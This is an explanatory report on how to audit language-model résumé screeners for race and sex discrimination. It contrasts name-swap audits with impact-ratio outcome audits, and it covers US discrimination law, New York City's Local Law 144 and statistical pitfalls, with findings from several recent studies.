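# Name-swap audits and impact ratios for language model résumé screening

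## Résumé screening by language models and the two ways of auditing it

Résumé screening is the early stage of hiring when an employer narrows a large pool of applicants to the few a recruiter will review closely or interview. Employers have long used software for part of this work, and in recent years they have also used language models. These programs learn to interpret and produce text from large amounts of it, and they can compare a résumé with a job description much as a recruiter would.

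US law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether a person or a program does the screening, and two kinds of audit check for such discrimination. A name-swap audit submits the same résumé under names that signal different groups and compares the decisions. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. An outcome audit takes the real applicants and compares how often the tool advanced each group. Its usual statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The two audits can give different results for the same tool and applicants.

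### What the model does with a résumé

Older machine-learning screeners learned to predict the rating of a new application from an employer's past applications and the ratings people had given them. A language model needs only instructions. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a simple screener of this kind for teaching posts in a Texas school district. For each applicant, they gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They asked it to summarise the applicant's qualifications and to give marks from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and an overall hiring recommendation. The screener was a demonstration, and as far as they knew, the district used no algorithm. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

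Someone has to choose a cutoff score before an auditor can calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When they counted a 4 or a 5, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 or above the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The pool of 801 people was too small to estimate the differences at the higher cutoffs precisely. Still, an outcome audit evaluates a tool together with its cutoff, and a different cutoff can give a different result from the same scores.

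Other screeners return a yes or no instead of a score. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications and recorded whether the model would call each applicant back. This format suits both audits well because nobody has to pick a cutoff to turn scores into decisions.

A recruiter may instead want the applicants ranked. In the main analysis of *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model scored freelancers one at a time for projects on the platform Malt. Because recruiters often compare candidates with each other, the researchers then had the model rank three profiles for the same project. An applicant's rank depends on who else is in the batch, so the same résumé can come first in one group of three and last in another even if the model's assessment of it hasn't changed. An auditor who swaps the name on one résumé therefore also has to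 keep the competing résumés the same.

Some tools write a summary and leave the decision to a recruiter or a later step in the software. The model still shapes what the decision-maker sees. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested this with synthetic résumés and found that subtle differences in how summaries framed candidates with different names made later hiring judgments less stable. An audit of such a tool has to include the decision, because the summary alone has no selection rate.

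Retrieval, unlike these methods, selects résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement, without the model producing an assessment of the applicant. The model converts each résumé and the advertisement into long lists of numbers called embeddings, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then computes how close each résumé is to the advertisement and puts the closest ones forward. It usually uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings treated as directions in space. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this with three embedding models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the top 10% for each job. They put a name at the top of each résumé. Because the name is part of the text, it is included in the embedding and can move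 the résumé closer to the advertisement or further away.

Commercial products often chain several of these steps. A system may retrieve a few hundred résumés from a database, score them, and write summaries of the top twenty. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment systems and traced a shift from programs that match one person to one job towards agents that search for candidates, compare them and sometimes act on the result. They object to combining these steps into a single "AI match score" because the steps have different inputs and different consequences for the people concerned. An applicant who is dropped at retrieval never receives a score, so a name-swap audit of the scoring step would miss whatever happened to that person.

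The standard for a good screener is much the same whatever its form. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes it as assessing job-relevant evidence consistently under the organisation's own rules, and keeping that evidence separate from cues that should not affect the judgment. An applicant's name is one of the clearest examples of such a cue.

### How far employers use it

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures, partly because their respondents and questions differ. SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of its respondents worked in organisations that use AI in human resources, and that 27% reported its use in recruiting. The recruiting uses included scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements as well as parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs, so the share that screens applicants with AI is presumably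 lower than 27%.

Hiring managers report more AI use than SHRM's figures show. Resume Genius polled 1,000 of them across the United States; 79% said their company uses AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% listed screening or ranking applications as a use (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). This is a commercial poll, and part of the gap may arise because managers count their own chatbot use, while a human-resources department would count only tools it had adopted. A survey table in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) is consistent with that explanation. Of 1,725 respondents, 36.3% used AI weekly or daily for human-resources purposes and 26.2% never did.

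None of these surveys separates language models from other kinds of AI, so there is no firm figure for how many employers use language models to screen résumés. A substantial minority of employers probably screen résumés with some kind of AI. The share of applicants screened this way is probably larger, because large employers are more likely to use AI. SHRM found that 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more employees used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

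Accounts differ on how much recruiters check the output. Bramwell describes AI as mostly supporting early-stage and administrative work, with people still making the decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is less reassuring. It draws on conversations with 30 employers. The legal publisher Chambers quotes its key finding that many employers engaged in automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement, and often do not realise it. The sample is small and the finding is tentative, but where it holds, the tool is making the hiring decisions at that stage, so an audit of the tool covers the whole stage.

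### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination, and the two audits correspond to them fairly closely.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Title VII makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of" such a trait. A claimant need only show that the trait was "a motivating factor" in the employment practice, even if other factors also played a part.

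Disparate impact does not require such a motive. It arises when a neutral practice selects one group at a lower rate and the job does not justify the practice. The Supreme Court established this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores. It held that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress later wrote the test into the statute. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. If the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the claimant may treat the whole process as one practice. This could matter for screening software with several stages. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but it still loses if it refuses to adopt an acceptable alternative that the claimant has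 put forward.

The name-swap audit is relevant to disparate treatment. The two versions of a résumé differ only in the group they signal, so if a tool systematically favours one version, the signal must have affected the decision. That is close to a motivating factor under the statute, but disparate treatment in law is intentional discrimination, and it is far from obvious that a program's sensitivity to names shows intent by the employer who bought it.

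The impact ratio bears on only the first step of a disparate-impact analysis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, made this distinction in guidance on algorithmic tools that it has since removed. The guidance dealt with whether a selection procedure has a disproportionately large negative effect on a group, and expressly set aside whether the tool validly measures traits that the job requires. In this report, "adverse impact" means the measured difference in rates, and "disparate impact" means the legal wrong that such a difference may or may not amount to. Federal support for disparate-impact law has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on it are unconstitutional, although, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), that opinion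 neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims.

An employer who finds a low impact ratio cannot correct the disparate impact by lowering the cutoff for the group that did badly. That would mean treating applicants differently by race or sex, and Title VII separately bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

### One applicant pool, two results

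An invented example, which later sections also use, shows how the two audits can give different results. Suppose an employer advertises one job and a language model gives a yes or a no on each résumé. All 460 applicants have reported their race.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced by the tool | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0.75 |

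White applicants have the highest selection rate, 40%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is their 30% rate divided by 40%, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. If Black applicants had advanced at the White rate, 24 would have advanced instead of 18.

The auditor then runs all 460 résumés, from both White and Black applicants, through the tool twice, once with a White-coded name and once with a Black-coded name. Nothing else on the résumé changes. The tool makes the same decision both times for 440 résumés. The other 20 are discordant pairs, in which the two versions receive different decisions. The tool advances only the White-coded version in 11 of these pairs and only the Black-coded version in 9.

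The name-swap gap is the difference between the selection rates of the two sets of résumés. Every résumé that advances under both names counts equally on both sides and cancels out, as does every résumé that fails under both, so only the discordant pairs remain:

(11 − 9) / 460 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The two audits examine the same model, job and applicants, and neither contains an arithmetical mistake, but their results differ greatly. When both are expressed as differences in rates, rather than using the ratio, the gap between the real groups is 10 percentage points and the gap produced by changing the names is 0.4. An employer who commissioned only the outcome audit would have reason to call a lawyer, while one who commissioned only the name-swap audit would probably take no action.

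The two audits can also disagree on real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues ran both on their teaching applicants. With the cutoff at 4, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants. But when the researchers changed the names and other signals of group membership, the models generally gave somewhat higher scores to the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions than to the White ones. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, summarises a later version of the study with eleven models and describes the impact ratios as too imprecise for strong conclusions. The disagreement may therefore be real or may reflect noise in one of the audits.

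The same doubt applies to the hypothetical applicant pool. The employer has to decide whether to keep using the tool before anyone has explained the difference between 10 points and 0.4. It is still unclear whether the tool discriminates against Black applicants, and which of the two numbers, if either, could be used to determine this.

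## What a name-swap audit measures

The name-swap audit is based on field experiments in which researchers randomly assigned names to résumés and counted employers' replies. Auditors of language models often use the same lists of names.

### The field experiments

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one résumé in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Across 4,870 résumés, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-coded names and 6.45% of those with Black-coded names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Better credentials raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for White-coded names but only 0.5 for Black-coded names, so the gap was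 wider among the stronger résumés.

Most of these employers treated the two groups alike, usually by calling nobody back. Employers treated the groups differently for 157 advertisements, favouring the White-coded names in 111 cases and the Black-coded names in 46.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black-coded name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

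An employer who received two identical résumés would probably have become suspicious, so both experiments also varied the rest of the application and relied on random assignment to even out the differences between the groups. A language model that receives each application in a fresh session has no record of the previous one, so the auditor can change only the name and compare the two decisions directly.

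### Auditing a model step by step

The auditor first needs résumés on which the decision could go either way, because a very strong or very weak one will get the same answer under any name. For this reason, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses short synthetic profiles at three levels of difficulty, with the borderline group the largest. The profiles contained no name, pronoun, age or location, and no school or employer that might suggest a group, so the added name was the only signal of group.

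Real applications make an audit more realistic, but they contain many clues that can contradict the new name. The supplemental material for *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* describes how Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges, and mentions of a husband or wife or of ethnic background from a Texas school district's applications. They then gave each synthetic applicant a new name, matching pronouns, and one of three large, diverse Texas universities picked at random.

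Next the auditor chooses names. Bertrand and Mullainathan started from Massachusetts birth certificates and took the names with the highest ratio of frequency in one racial group to frequency in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not perceive that way. Kline and colleagues added names from North Carolina speeding tickets and required that more than 90% of the people with a name belong to one race. Gaebler and colleagues took real full names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 that most strongly signalled each combination of race and sex. An audit needs many names per group, since one odd name could otherwise produce the whole gap.

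Before the main test, the auditor should check that the model connects the names with the intended groups. Auditors usually do this by showing the model the names or the altered applications and asking only for the applicant's race and sex.

The auditor then fixes the prompt and the settings. The most important setting is the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. At zero, the model should always give its most likely answer, but in practice identical requests can still produce different answers. Morla and colleagues ran one model themselves at temperature zero, and it returned the same score for 97.3% of repeated requests. Three models they used through an online service, where they could not set the temperature, did so for only 35% to 56%. A pair can therefore be discordant even if the name had no effect. To measure this noise, the auditor has to submit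 some résumés more than once under the same name.

Finally, the auditor matches each decision with the decision on the other version of the same résumé. In a side test for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) accidentally put the Black-coded and White-coded names on different applications. The raw figures showed a difference of 0.32 against the Black-coded names, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

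### The gap and McNemar's test

The calculation for the invented pool works for any audit with yes-or-no decisions. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the tool advances only the White-coded version, *c* the number in which it advances only the Black-coded version, and *n* the number of all pairs. The name-swap gap in percentage points is then:

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

A positive gap favours the White-coded names. In the invented pool, *b* is 11 and *c* is 9.

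McNemar's test shows whether the pool's 0.4-point gap could easily be chance. It uses only the discordant pairs. If the name has no systematic effect, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way, so *b* and *c* should come out roughly equal. The difference *b* − *c* then averages zero, with a variance of *b* + *c*. Dividing the squared difference by that variance gives a number that can be compared with a standard reference distribution, chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The usual version first subtracts 1 from the difference, a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

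χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For the invented pool this is (2 − 1)² / 20 = 0.05. The conventional threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the result is nowhere near it. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 11 to 9 more than four times out of five. With the same 20 discordant pairs, a split of 15 to 5 would have given 4.05 and passed the threshold. (How many pairs an audit needs is a matter for the section on small samples.)

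The test assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who uses the same job advertisement for several pairs has to account for the dependence between them, for instance by treating each advertisement as one observation.

When the tool returns scores, the auditor averages the differences within pairs instead. If the audit compares more than two groups, the spread across them has to be compared with the spread across the same number of identical runs. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the difference between only two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact.

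### Fourteen models on the same pairs

The largest recent audit to follow this design is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from companies like those in Kline and colleagues' experiment and built four pairs of synthetic profiles for each posting. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in first and last name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. All the models received the same prompt and ran at temperature zero.

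The table gives the results for all 24,024 pairs per model. The gender gap comes from a second set of 48,048 pairs, and a positive gap means the model favoured men. Grok-4.1-fast has no gender result.

| Model | Said yes (race test) | Only White-coded advanced | Only Black-coded advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
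| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
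| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the only one to favour White-coded names. Four of the later models showed no significant race gap, and the other nine favoured Black-coded names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Two of those nine results, for Gemini and Grok, lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favour men. Ten later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and two showed no gender gap.

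GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. (Gao and colleagues call GPT-3.5's gap larger because they give the human figure as 1.6.) The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants and GPT-3.5 accepted 91%. It rejected roughly 8% of the White-coded applicants and 10% of the Black-coded ones.

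Gao and colleagues read their results as a reversal between model generations and suggest that developers' efforts to align their models caused it. That is plausible, but the earlier generation consists of one model from 2023, so the effect of its age can't be separated from the effects of its other peculiarities, such as accepting nearly everybody. The eleven models in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, which generally favoured the minority versions slightly, included two from 2023, Claude 2 and Claude Instant. A gap in favour of White-coded names may therefore not have been typical even of 2023 models.

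The finding that models which favour Black-coded names also tend to favour women depends on the same model. Across the other twelve models with both results, the race and gender gaps are essentially uncorrelated. The evidence is stronger that the later models differ from each other. Two Llama models released a few months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, so an employer learns little about one model from an audit of a related one.

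The gap can be small even when many pairs are discordant. GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but almost equal numbers favored each group, so the gap was only 0.16 points. Either the model responded to particular names in ways that cancelled out between the groups, or its answers varied at random. An applicant might reasonably object to either, but neither is a systematic preference for one race.

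### From "no gap" to "no different treatment"

When a name-swap audit finds no gap, how strongly it supports the conclusion that the tool does not treat applicants differently by race depends first on how precise the result is. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models on synthetic applications for jobs, loans and emergency care, and none of their 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction. In hiring, the race gap in callbacks was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2, so a gap as large as the one found in GPT-3.5 is very unlikely for these five models taken together.

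They also tested whether their method could detect a disparity by planting disparities of known size in some of the rankings and checking how much of each their analysis recovered. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 but could not reliably distinguish a planted 0.10 from zero. For the hiring rankings, they added an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out a gap at or above a preset size. This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, which a small or noisy audit can produce even when the tool has a disparity.

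The gap an audit measures is an average over jobs and applicants, even when it is estimated precisely. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference between men and women, yet some of the companies they studied favoured men and others favoured women. A model could likewise favour women for some jobs and men for others, and an audit that pooled the jobs could show no gap.

Suppose the audit is precise and the gap is close to zero in every job. The conclusion that the tool does not treat applicants differently by race still needs four premises:

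1. The name changes only the group to which the applicant seems to belong.
2. The model registers that group.
3. The test resembles the way the employer uses the tool.
4. Group membership acts through the name.

The third premise can fail because results change with the prompt and surrounding context, and the fourth can fail because other features of a résumé can act as proxies for race. Later sections cover both problems. The first two premises concern the names themselves, and there is a fair amount of evidence on them.

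### What names signal besides race

The oldest concern about name-swap audits is that names signal social class as well as race. For each name in their experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the percentage of babies' mothers who had finished high school. The average was 92% for the White-coded women's names and 61% for the Black-coded women's names. Among all girls born in Massachusetts in the same period, the figures were 84% for White girls and 70% for Black girls, so choosing the most distinctive names roughly doubled the class difference.

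Within each race, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers did not receive more callbacks, as they should have if employers were reacting to class. Among the Black-coded women's names, Aisha had the best-educated mothers and the lowest callback rate, 2.2%, while Latonya had the least-educated mothers and a rate of 9.1%. These rates are very noisy, though, because there were only about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's. Kline and colleagues, with far more data, also found no detectable differences between first names within a race and sex group. Gaebler and colleagues similarly report that the particular name had little effect on language models beyond the group it signalled.

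These tests compare names within a group, so they can't rule out that a model assigns a lower status to all Black-coded names. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers about the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers judged Black-coded names to be of lower status in 56% of ratings, and White-coded names in none. Of four language models given the same task, one judged 93% of the Black-coded names to be of lower status and another judged none to be. The volunteers also assumed in 95% of ratings that Hispanic-coded names belonged to someone born abroad, so a gap for those names could reflect national origin as easily as ethnicity.

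An association of this kind may not affect a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) uses surnames as an example. A model that links a surname to an elite university shows a status association, but that alone is not evidence that it would select people with that surname more often.

Names also suggest an applicant's age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from births between 1974 and 1979, which suited applicants in their twenties in 2001. Kline and colleagues used the same birth years, and Gao and colleagues took their names from these two lists. People born in those years are now around 50, so the names suit entry-level applicants less well. Both names in a pair come from the same period, so most of the effect of age should cancel out, but a model may not associate Emily and Lakisha with the same age.

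A model's choice between names can depend more on the age they suggest than on race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested small open models by asking which of two first names better fitted a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the names' gender had the largest influence, followed by age, popularity and race. Many of the sentences were about birthdays, school or retirement, which makes age relevant, and none of the choices was a hiring decision. But an auditor who pairs a common White-coded name from one decade with a rare Black-coded name from another could easily mistake an effect of age or popularity for an effect of race.

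A name's rarity also affects how language models split it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer one becomes several, and rarity differs between racial groups. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) maps which of nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter rolls are single tokens in twelve language models. It also compares 200 pairs of whole and split names from the same race and sex groups, matched on frequency and length to separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity. Bhetwal and colleagues saw no sign that the number of tokens influenced which names their models chose, so splitting is probably a smaller concern than class or age, at least in that task.

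If an audit finds a gap in favour of White-coded names, the model could be reacting to class instead of race, or to both. This problem is less serious if the audit finds no gap, because a class effect could hide a racial one only by working in the opposite direction. The model would have to penalise Black-coded names for race and reward them about equally for signalling a poorer background. That could happen in a model trained to be considerate towards disadvantaged people, but it is a more complicated explanation than the absence of any effect. The gaps in favour of Black-coded names in later models are also hard to explain by a simple penalty for low status, which would favour White-coded names.

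### Whether the model registers the group

If a model does not associate a name with a group, an audit will show no gap, even if the model would treat applicants differently when their race was stated. For Black-coded names, this risk seems small with current models. All four models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the intended race of every name, as did the ten volunteers. Gaebler and colleagues ran their check with whole applications. Some of the weaker models refused to answer or wrote nonsense, but when they named a race and sex, the answer closely matched the intended one. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run such a check on their five models, and they acknowledge that weak recognition of the names could have reduced the differences they measured.

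White-coded applications can be harder to recognise. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) added names, pronouns and a line about affiliations and languages to 2,484 anonymous résumés. Four models, questioned about a sample of the resulting versions, identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic ones in at least 98.5% of answers but the White ones in only 8%. In most of the other answers about White versions, the models said they could not tell. They seem to have treated a White applicant as one without any particular race. Comparing the Black and White versions would then measure the effect of signalling that an applicant is Black, relative to signalling no race.

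Adding more cues makes the group easier to recognise but weakens the claim that only the group has changed. Membership in a professional society, for example, may suggest race but may also look like a qualification. Keita and colleagues had this problem with gender. Their male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, and the male versions received higher salary estimates. A follow-up varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the difference, and the wording accounted for the rest.

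A model that correctly identifies the race associated with a name in a separate test may still ignore race when comparing an applicant's work experience with a job description. That would be a good result for the employer, and it is what an audit with no gap is supposed to show. But the separate test can't distinguish this from a case in which the model would have used the applicant's race if something on the résumé had made it more prominent.

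## What an impact ratio measures

An outcome audit uses a tool's decisions about real applicants rather than altered résumés. Impact ratios are easy to calculate from these decisions but harder to interpret, because applicants in different groups may also differ in experience, education and many other ways.

### The four-fifths rule

The ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024).

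The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85 for Black, 0.80 for Hispanic and 0.75 for American Indian applicants. Only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below the 0.80 threshold, since a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

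The same document describes the rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, "not intended as a legal definition". The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. In the EEOC's example, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the national figures behind the example are large enough to rule out chance, so the agencies would find adverse impact.

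A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual. For example, an employer that works hard to attract women may receive many more applications from them, including some from less qualified candidates. Its selection rate for women could then fall.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A difference of 2 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.98 if the leading group's rate is 90%, but 0.60 if it is 5%. The field experiments with names illustrate this. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67, while the contact rates in Kline and colleagues' larger experiment give roughly 0.92. As a group, the employers in the larger experiment treated applicants differently by race, but they would have passed the four-fifths rule easily.

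### New York City's calculation

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 made the impact ratio a routine requirement for hiring software. Under the law, an employer or employment agency may screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool went through a bias audit in the past year and information about the audit is public. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers and what the auditor has to calculate.

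The rule covers a tool if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or other simplified output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The rule therefore appears not to cover a tool whose score a recruiter treats as one of several equally weighted criteria.

For a tool that selects applicants, a group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the city's worked example, the tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. It advances 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor must report separate figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

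A tool that only scores applicants has no selection rate, and the rule replaces it with a "scoring rate":

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the whole sample's median / all members of the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group

The city's example here is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The ratio for White applicants is 0.58, because 37.5% of them score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants.

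Nothing in the rule's calculations sets a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows 0.58 can comply with Local Law 144 just as well as one whose audit shows 0.98, as long as it publishes the figure. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, make this complaint from the side of an auditing firm: an audit can find a tool outside the four-fifths range and no action follows. (A later section covers the audits that employers have published and how the city enforces the law.)

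### Why the median can mislead

The city's department first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the scoring metrics, found that this ratio of averages seemed to under-detect bias consistently, and argued that the metrics proposed under the law are not reliable. The median in the final rule at least gives one cutoff for everyone, but about half the applicants pass it, and an employer with hundreds of applications for one job may want to see only a tenth of them.

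Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 0.8 in the other. The median of the whole sample is zero, so half of each group scores above it and the impact ratio is 1.0.

Now let the employer set a cutoff *c* above the median. Write Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Then:

share of the more spread-out group that passes = 1 − Φ(c)

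share of the less spread-out group that passes = 1 − Φ(c / 0.8)

When *c* is 1.28, a tenth of the more spread-out group passes. Dividing 1.28 by 0.8 gives 1.60, so only about 5.5% of the other group passes, and the ratio is about 0.55. The table shows the values in between.

| More spread-out group passing | Less spread-out group passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 25.6% | 0.85 |
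| 20% | 14.6% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.40 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 once the employer advances less than about a quarter of the group whose scores are more spread out. A model could produce this pattern if, for instance, it gave middling scores to applicants whose colleges and former employers it had little information about.

An impact ratio computed at the median can hide a larger disparity at a stricter cutoff, even when both groups' scores have the same spread. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores with the same standard deviation, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. At the median, 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other pass, a ratio of 0.85. At a cutoff that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group, 6.9% of the other group passes, and the ratio is 0.69.

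Language models often give whole-number marks on a short scale, so many applicants tie. The rule counts only scores *above* the median. If the median mark is 4 out of 5, only applicants with a 5 count, even if the employer interviews everyone with a 4. If more than half the applicants get a 5, nobody is above the median, so every scoring rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. Where the cutoff falls could change an audit's conclusion, as the choice between a 4 and a 5 did for Gaebler and colleagues' teaching applicants.

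The city sets only the minimum calculations, so if an employer has settled on a cutoff, the auditor can also report selection rates at that cutoff, and preferably at a few near it.

### From "above 0.8" to "no adverse impact"

A vendor's audit might report a lowest impact ratio of 0.86. An employer can conclude from this that the tool has no adverse impact on its applicants only if the audit used the employer's cutoff, the data describe the job in question, the records put applicants in the right groups, and there were enough applicants for the ratio to be reliable.

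An employer that planned to interview everyone who scored at least 4 may raise the cutoff to 5 if it gets too many applications, and the old ratio then no longer applies. The tool's cutoff is also only one step in hiring. If the tool's ratio is 0.86 and the interviews that follow have a ratio of 0.90, with the same group ahead both times, the ratio for the whole process is 0.86 × 0.90, or about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it. Under the Guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole process and usually examine the separate steps only if it has an adverse impact, whereas a New York audit covers only the tool.

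The Guidelines also call for an assessment of each job, while New York lets several employers pool their historical data. Pooling can hide a low ratio in one job, which is one reason to count adverse impact in each position as well as in the pooled data, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) does. New York's law also does not specify which dates or places the data should come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the populations in some published audits that the applicants were not from New York.

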